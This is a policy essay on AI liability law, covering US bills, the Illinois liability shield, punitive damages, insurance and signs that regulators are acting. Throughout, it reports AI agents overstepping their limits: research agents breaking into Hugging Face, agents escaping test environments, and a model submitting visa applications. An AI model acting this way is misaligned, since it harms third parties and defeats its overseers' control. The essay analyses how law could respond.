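Hugging Face would have another difficulty under the AI LEAD Act, because the bill judges defects "at the time of sale or distribution" and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the research model that did most of the damage. Hugging Face's lawyers could point out that the bill counts a company that builds AI for its own use as a developer, but the tests for a defect would still refer to a sale. The senators wrote the bill ten months before the break-in, and it resembles a consumer product law.

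Proposals since then have concentrated on agents. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a provision that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. That bill's civil penalties would normally go to the government, so they would not pay for a victim's clean-up.

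The words "unintended" and "third parties" address two weaknesses of existing law. Computer-crime law generally requires intent, and a third party has no contract with the developer. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, addresses the intent requirement more directly. It would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

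These bills will probably help the rejected job applicant less, since a low score from a hiring tool is hard to describe as an agent's misconduct. A legislature that passed only a law on agents would still have to decide what to do about ordinary software.

The AI LEAD Act would also apply to harm that occurred before the Act became law, as long as the victim sued afterward. This may compensate past victims, but it cannot change how companies tested their systems in the past. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that applying the Act retroactively could raise due process concerns, because companies could owe money under rules that did not exist when they acted.

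### Shields for developers

Some proposals would instead create a safe harbour, which protects developers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that these harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion in property damage. The ARCH Act would make developers pay for nearly the same disasters no matter how careful they had been.

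OpenAI backed the Illinois bill in April 2026, and Sam Altman later suggested liability for autonomous cyberattacks. The two positions are compatible, because a company could accept responsibility for such attacks and still want protection from claims large enough to destroy it.

Under SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, an AI developer whose carelessness killed 100 people could owe their families nothing. A developer could qualify for this liability shield by publishing a safety protocol that explains how it assesses critical risks, what it does to reduce them and how it judges whether those measures work. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so many companies would have to do little more to qualify. Developers could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.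 Those alternatives could give the public more in return for the shield if someone enforced them.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower liability shield in the RISE Act of 2025. It would protect AI developers when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other "learned professionals" use their products at work, if the developers disclose information about training data and evaluation methods. Lummis argued that a patchwork of liability rules was discouraging investment and leaving professionals unsure who was responsible, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill's text on the U.S. Senate site makes exceptions for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

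If a diagnostic tool missed a tumour, the patient would have to sue the doctor for malpractice, and would probably lose if the doctor had reasonably relied on the tool. This arrangement makes sense for errors that a competent doctor can catch, but works badly for a flaw that affects one patient in a thousand, which a single doctor may never notice. The developer can compare results from many hospitals, but the liability shield would give it less reason to do so.

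### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but victims cannot collect more than the company has. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the developer has $20 billion in assets, its expected liability is at most $20 million a year. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and removes the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

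A company's expected liability is at most p × min(H, A), where p is the probability of the accident, H is the harm and A is the company's assets. Once H is larger than A, the company has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller. If a company with $20 billion in assets had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, halving the harm would save society an expected $50 million, but the company would still lose its $20 billion in an accident.

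Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The richest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, but much of that value lies in their share price and could disappear in the same catastrophe. A legal cap on damages would create a similar gap. Under a $20 billion cap, even a company with a trillion dollars in cash would expect to pay only $20 million. The main argument for a cap is that insurers would know the most they could lose.

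Strict liability does not solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that strict liability gives developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". That is persuasive when a company with $20 billion could cause an accident with $1 billion in damages, but much less so when the damages could reach $100 billion. The ARCH Act would help a little by letting victims collect from several developers.

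### Punitive damages for near misses

In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, the law professor who defends relying on tort law, proposed making developers pay before a catastrophe, since victims could not collect enough after one. When a developer's system caused a smaller accident that the developer could afford to pay for, courts would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. American courts usually reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either if the accident revealed a risk of something far worse.

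In the example, the developer's expected liability is $80 million too low. Suppose the same model has a 2 per cent chance each year of a near miss, such as an escape that does $10 million of damage before someone stops it. A punitive award of $4 billion would make up the difference, because 0.02 × $4 billion is $80 million. The developer would then have good reason to buy the $50 million precaution, provided it prevented near misses as well as catastrophes.

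The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were 0.2 per cent, the award would have to be $40 billion, which is twice what the company has. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and doubling that estimate would double the award. Companies would have a stronger motive to hide their near misses, so the scheme would have to require them to report them.

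American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. An award of $90 million, nine times compensation of $10 million, would add only $1.8 million to the developer's expected liability. Courts may sometimes consider harm that nearly happened, but in 2007 the Supreme Court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include most potential victims of a catastrophe. A legislature could instead impose a civil penalty for near misses, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

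Even a smaller award could help by making companies more willing to sue. A company like Hugging Face has little reason to sue a powerful developer over clean-up costs, but it might reconsider if the award could be nine times as large.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also supports requiring developers to carry insurance, which would make more money available for damages than the developer has. If the company in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover and its insurer judged the risk correctly, the premium would be at least $100 million a year. The $50 million precaution would then pay for itself. The insurer would also want to inspect the company's tests. But if the insurer could not tell a careful developer from a careless one, it would charge both the same, and insurance could make developers less careful.

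Insurance on that scale does not appear to be available. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million would raise the total in the example from $20 billion to $20.3 billion, and the expected payment from $20 million to $20.3 million. The same policy would make a far larger difference for a start-up with $5 million in assets, if it could afford the premium.

A law requiring $100 billion of cover would in effect let insurers decide which models to allow. Supporters might reply that a company should not impose a risk on strangers if nobody will insure it. But insurers may refuse because they lack data or capital, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model is too dangerous. Legislators who want a ban could defend it more openly by proposing it directly.

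Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund if any one of them has a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability at about that level. If six AI developers each promised $10 billion to a similar fund, they could cover $60 billion of a $100 billion loss. Each developer would have a reason to watch its rivals' safety, although careful developers would also pay for the mistakes of careless ones. No such fund could compensate victims after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts and the financial system.

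### The case against strict liability

Strict liability poses the greatest risk to small developers and those that publish their models' weights. The AI LEAD Act exempts neither group, and publishing weights would probably count as distribution. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. But people predictably remove the safeguards from open models, so this defence may often fail. A developer that gives its model away would also earn nothing from it to cover claims, while most of the benefits would go to other people. Strict liability can discourage useful products in this situation.

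A legislature could protect these developers by limiting who is covered. The ARCH Act applies only to developers that have used more than about 10^26 computing operations in a training run, and its liability for open-weight models covers only foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. But a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall outside the Act, and people could still misuse published weights after the five years end. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, instead sets one threshold at an average of 25 million monthly American users. That would spare small companies, but it could miss a dangerous model still in testing, which has no public users.

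Causation is a harder problem, because claimants have to prove it even under strict liability. Suppose 100 people each lose $1 million after following a chatbot's advice, and in each case there is a 20 per cent chance that the advice caused the loss. Every claim fails the "more likely than not" test, so the developer pays nothing, although it probably caused about $20 million of harm. If the chance were 60 per cent, every claim could succeed, and the developer would pay $100 million for about $60 million of harm.

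A statute could make the developer pay each person in proportion to the probability, which would come to $20 million in the first case and $60 million in the second. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the ARCH Act does this. A 1980 California case offers a partial precedent. The state's Supreme Court let people harmed by a drug recover from its manufacturers according to market share, because the plaintiffs could not show which company had made the pills. Proportional liability would still require someone to estimate the probability, and experts could disagree widely about whether a terrorist would have succeeded without a model's help.

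The remaining objection is that existing law may be enough. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products. Negligence law also already applies to developers that ignore warnings. Bexis objects that the AI LEAD Act's findings appear to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found a company liable. On this view, Congress could settle the rules before judges have learned which ones work.

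The Center for AI Safety replies, in effect, that waiting does harm because legal uncertainty may deter victims from suing. Courts also learn little from cases that companies settle. A liability statute need not freeze the technology either. The Senate Judiciary Committee points out that the AI LEAD Act, for example, would not prescribe the steps a developer must take. The Act would leave courts to judge each product, much as they do now.

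The objections to liability are weakest for damage that a large developer's own agents do to strangers during tests. Liability for this damage would not fall on small companies that give software away, and the developer should have logs showing what its agents did. Existing law is also least certain in these cases. A legislature that could not agree on liability for all AI could begin with them.

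## What would show that deferral is ending?

Deferral ends when a government makes a decision on accountability, control or liability that companies must follow. A good indicator of this concerns one of those three decisions and is public, so readers can check it without relying on unnamed officials. It is also something that a government intending to keep waiting would be unlikely to produce. A new AI research institute would not qualify because, although it is public and expensive, it settles none of the three decisions.

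An example with invented numbers shows why actions that are hard for a government to take are stronger evidence than easy ones. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government has stopped deferring. Suppose also that the chance of a hearing on AI in a given year is 90 per cent if the government has stopped and 70 per cent if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a hearing should raise the observer's estimate only to 24 per cent. Now suppose the chance that a regulator fines a company that fights the case is 30 per cent if the government has stopped deferring and 2 per cent if it hasn't. Such a fine should raise the estimate to 79 per cent. A year without one should lower it only to 15 per cent, because fines take a long time even when officials are determined.

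Bills, hearings and official statements often come before a decision, but they also appear in years when no decision follows. Enforcement of a binding duty against a company that resisted it would prove that deferral is ending. The resistance matters because willing compliance doesn't show whether the rule can compel a company to act.

Early signs that deferral is ending appeared in late 2026. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. In the United States, Democrats are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and liability, though the Reuters report behind this news did not identify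 a specific bill (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). EconoTimes also reports that Australia accepted 18 recommendations from an AI review. The recommendations call for officials to consider deadlines for reporting cyber incidents that involve AI agents, but set no reporting rule or start date.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | Decision | Threshold | Met by early December 2026? | Likely false alarm |
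|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application dates hold | Accountability and control | The duty starts on the date in the law, and officials are free to enforce it | Yes for general-purpose models in the EU, no for high-risk systems | The duty starts, but officials have promised not to impose fines |
| First fine or corrective order | Control | A company contests a decision under an AI law, loses, and pays or obeys | Not in the EU | A request for information, or a new investigation |
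| Release blocked | Control | Officials use a legal power to stop a model that its developer wants to offer | Once, in the United States | A developer delays a model because officials asked |
| Statute or appeal ruling | Liability | A law in force or an appeal court says who pays for a type of AI harm | From 9 December, for some harm to EU consumers | A settlement, or a ruling that only lets a case continue |
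| Staff and budgets | Control | An agency has funded posts and can test frontier models itself | Not clearly anywhere | A new office or a new name |
| Voluntary promises made binding | Accountability | Breaking the promise carries a legal penalty | Yes in California, no at federal level | The promise gets a deadline but stays voluntary |
| Insurance required or refused | Liability | A law requires cover, or developers stop because they cannot get it | Not for frontier developers | Insurers gain the option of excluding AI |

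### The EU's first steps towards a fine

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as scheduled in the AI Act. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. That same summer, by contrast, lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems nine days before the first of them would have begun.

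So far the Office has taken only the mildest step available to it. It sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

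The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Even a formal investigation would not show that deferral is ending if the Commission lacked the power to finish it. The AI Act exempts research activities, and the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that failing to assess the risks of internal research could still breach the Act, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches. OpenAI might also argue that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, although the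 duties had applied since August 2025. If the Commission dropped the case on either ground, control of models during testing would remain unsettled even in the EU.

A long period without fines would be much less informative. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The EU could therefore fine a company in the mid-2030s for something it did in 2026.

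### A blocked release in the United States

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 meet the threshold because officials used a legal power to take away models the company was already offering. Anthropic said in mid-June that it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

The export ban is still weak evidence of a settled rule. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, calls it abrupt, and developers cannot plan for a standard they first learn about through a ban. The ban also eased quickly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026) reports that the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model about two weeks later.

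On the same day as that approval, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). This is the false alarm in the table. President Trump's June order is voluntary (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), so OpenAI could in principle have refused.

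Two people told CNBC that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official said that it does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had not published the framework behind it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered.

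These reports make routine approval look more likely than the passing remark by Hashim and colleagues did, but they do not show that the government has settled who may stop a model. A company cannot easily appeal against a licence that officials deny issuing, and the next president could abandon the system without telling anyone. Publishing the framework would be an easy first step, but a statute or a court ruling that upheld the power would be much better evidence that deferral is ending.

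### Who would do the inspecting

A law on control achieves little if the regulator cannot check what developers tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, an MEP who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The AI Office now has a whistleblower channel, which could give it another source of information.

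National authorities are further behind. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up the contact points for their market surveillance authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026. These authorities will enforce most of the rules for hiring tools and other high-risk systems, so the number of states that have reported a contact point is a better guide to what will happen in December 2027 than ministers' speeches.

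In the United States, independence is a concern as well as size. The Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer contact could speed up decisions in an emergency, but it would also make it harder to tell whether a test result or the president's view of a company had decided a case.

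A convincing sign of capacity in either place would be a regulator publishing test results that contradict the developer's own. Staff numbers and budgets are easier to find but are weaker evidence, because an agency can hire lawyers and press officers without getting better at testing models.

### Liability and insurance

American courts could settle part of the liability question before Congress does, though probably not soon. In the Garcia case over Character.AI's chatbot, the first important ruling came seven months after the lawsuit, and the parties settled before any appeal. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. If that case moves at the same pace, its first important ruling would come in about June 2027, and an appeal would take longer.

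Britain has already settled how liability works for one kind of AI. A 2018 statute makes a self-driving car's insurer pay when the car causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed. No comparable rule covers AI agents or hiring tools in the places examined here.

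Insurers' refusal to cover AI would signal that deferral is ending only if it forced governments to decide, for example because developers told lawmakers that they could not release a model without insurance. In 2026 the largest developers kept releasing models despite having little insurance for new AI risks, so lawmakers did not face this pressure.

### A calendar

| Date | What is due | What to look for |
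|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | EU bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | A first case against a provider |
| 9 December 2026 | EU Product Liability Directive | National laws in force, then a successful claim over software |
| 31 December 2026 | Six developers engage outside auditors | The auditors' names and what they may inspect |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado, New York and Illinois laws | A penalty, or a federal attempt to block one of the laws |
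| January 2027 | New US Congress | A vote by a full chamber |
| 31 January 2027 | The six developers adopt minimum internal standards | Whether outsiders can read them |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for hiring tools and other listed uses | National authorities ready to enforce them |
| 2028 | First annual audits in Illinois | An audit that finds a fault, and the state's response |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for AI in regulated products | The same as in December 2027 |

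ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. The Commission can take a late state to court, but a victim generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so victims there might have to wait for the national law. ActuIA cites JPMorgan, which makes its customers bear the losses that its AI agent causes, as an example of the financial losses that the directive leaves out.

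The auditor deadline tests the administration more than the companies, because the useful evidence will be what officials do if a developer misses it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published the commitments through one of its accounts on X, so officials would find it hard to quietly ignore a failure to meet them.

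### What a missed or moved date would mean

A law can take effect on time without anyone enforcing it. If Colorado's attorney general finishes his rules late, for example, companies will have legal duties but face little risk of enforcement for a while. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, but a second promise of leniency after the rules are final would suggest that the state had postponed the decision by other means.

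The EU's date of 2 December 2027 deserves the closest attention, because lawmakers have already moved it once. The first postponement took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to the published law. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another by about April 2027. Lawmakers could move faster, but each month after that without a proposal makes the date more likely to hold. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January on a draft form for the impact assessments that some deployers of high-risk systems will have to complete from December 2027. This is mildly encouraging, because the Commission would have less reason to hurry with the form if it expected another delay.

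A second postponement would be more informative than the first, which lawmakers could reasonably blame on missing standards in 2026. If the standards are ready by the autumn of 2027 and lawmakers still move the date, they will no longer have that explanation. If the standards are late again, observers should ask what the Commission did in the extra 16 months to get them finished.

It also matters whether lawmakers change a law's duties along with its start date. Colorado postponed its first AI law by five months in 2025 and repealed the law's main duty the next year. A delay that leaves the duties unchanged may only give extra time to prepare, but a delay that comes with a promise to reconsider them is a reason to expect weaker duties.

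### Drug law after 1937

In the autumn of 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its maker, the S. E. Massengill Company, had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was safe. The 1906 drug law did not require such a test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

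A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, President Roosevelt signed a law that required companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. A company could start selling 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. Congress did not require the FDA's explicit approval until 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

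The closest similarity to 2026 is that officials improvised with existing law. The FDA used a labelling rule to remove a poison, and the Commerce Department used export law to stop a model it considered dangerous. In both cases, at least one bill was already pending in Congress. If lawmakers moved as quickly after the Hugging Face break-in as they did after the deaths, they would pass a law by about March 2027.

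But the 1937 deaths had an obvious cause and identifiable victims, while the summer's break-ins killed nobody and cost money for new servers and passwords. The example is also from a biased sample, because people remember disasters that led to laws better than those that didn't. And the 1938 law settled oversight but not liability. The original bill would have let injured consumers sue under federal law. Congress dropped this provision, and the Supreme Court noted in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that witnesses had considered it unnecessary because victims could already sue under state law. Lawmakers could easily make the same argument about AI after passing a strict testing law.

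### Nuclear liability before an accident

Congress settled much of the liability question for nuclear power before any major accident at an American reactor. In 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors, but insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage, and manufacturers and utilities were unwilling to take that risk. Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million on top of the insurance. The act capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case. Congress added the industry's shared fund in the 1970s.

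The Act is good evidence that a legislature can act on forecasts alone. It also shows why insurers' refusal can be a useful indicator, since the refusal was holding up an industry the government wanted to build.

The Price-Anderson Act may be a misleading precedent for AI because the pressure for it came from companies that had not yet built their reactors. AI developers have already released their products, so they can wait for a law much more easily than the utilities could. The Act also helped the industry as well as protecting the public. It originally set out where compensation would come from but left state law to decide who was at fault, and Congress did not limit companies' defences until 1966. The nearest AI parallel is OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield, although that bill offers victims no fund in return. A similar shield passed by Congress would end deferral on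 liability but leave many victims worse off than they are now.

### Where the signs from 2026 conflict

In the second half of 2026, American officials exercised control without a clear law, while EU officials had a clear law but had so far only asked questions. Which side seems further along depends on whether one judges by actions or by statutes. The statute seems the better guide to whether the question is settled, because the EU would have to amend it in public, whereas the White House could change its unpublished framework in an afternoon. The American actions are better evidence that officials are willing to confront a developer. It is not yet known whether the EU's AI Office is willing to do so.

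In both the EU and the US, official language conflicts with the record. Uuk recounts in his interview with Jahangir that Ursula von der Leyen used her State of the Union address to warn of AI agents escaping their environments. The EU had postponed its high-risk duties about two months earlier. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force took its first "action" in October, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Congress had let its own talks stall two weeks before that. Speeches and task forces are easier to produce than a statute, so they should count for less as evidence that deferral is ending.

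The indicators also differ by type of system. The dates for frontier model rules have held so far, while lawmakers have delayed or weakened the rules for hiring tools. A single verdict on whether deferral is ending would hide this difference.

Governments have made the least progress on liability, and none of the events in the calendar would settle who pays a company like Hugging Face. The Commission's decision about the OpenAI break-in could settle more about control than any of those events, because it involves a binding law, a company with reason to resist and a model that was still being tested.
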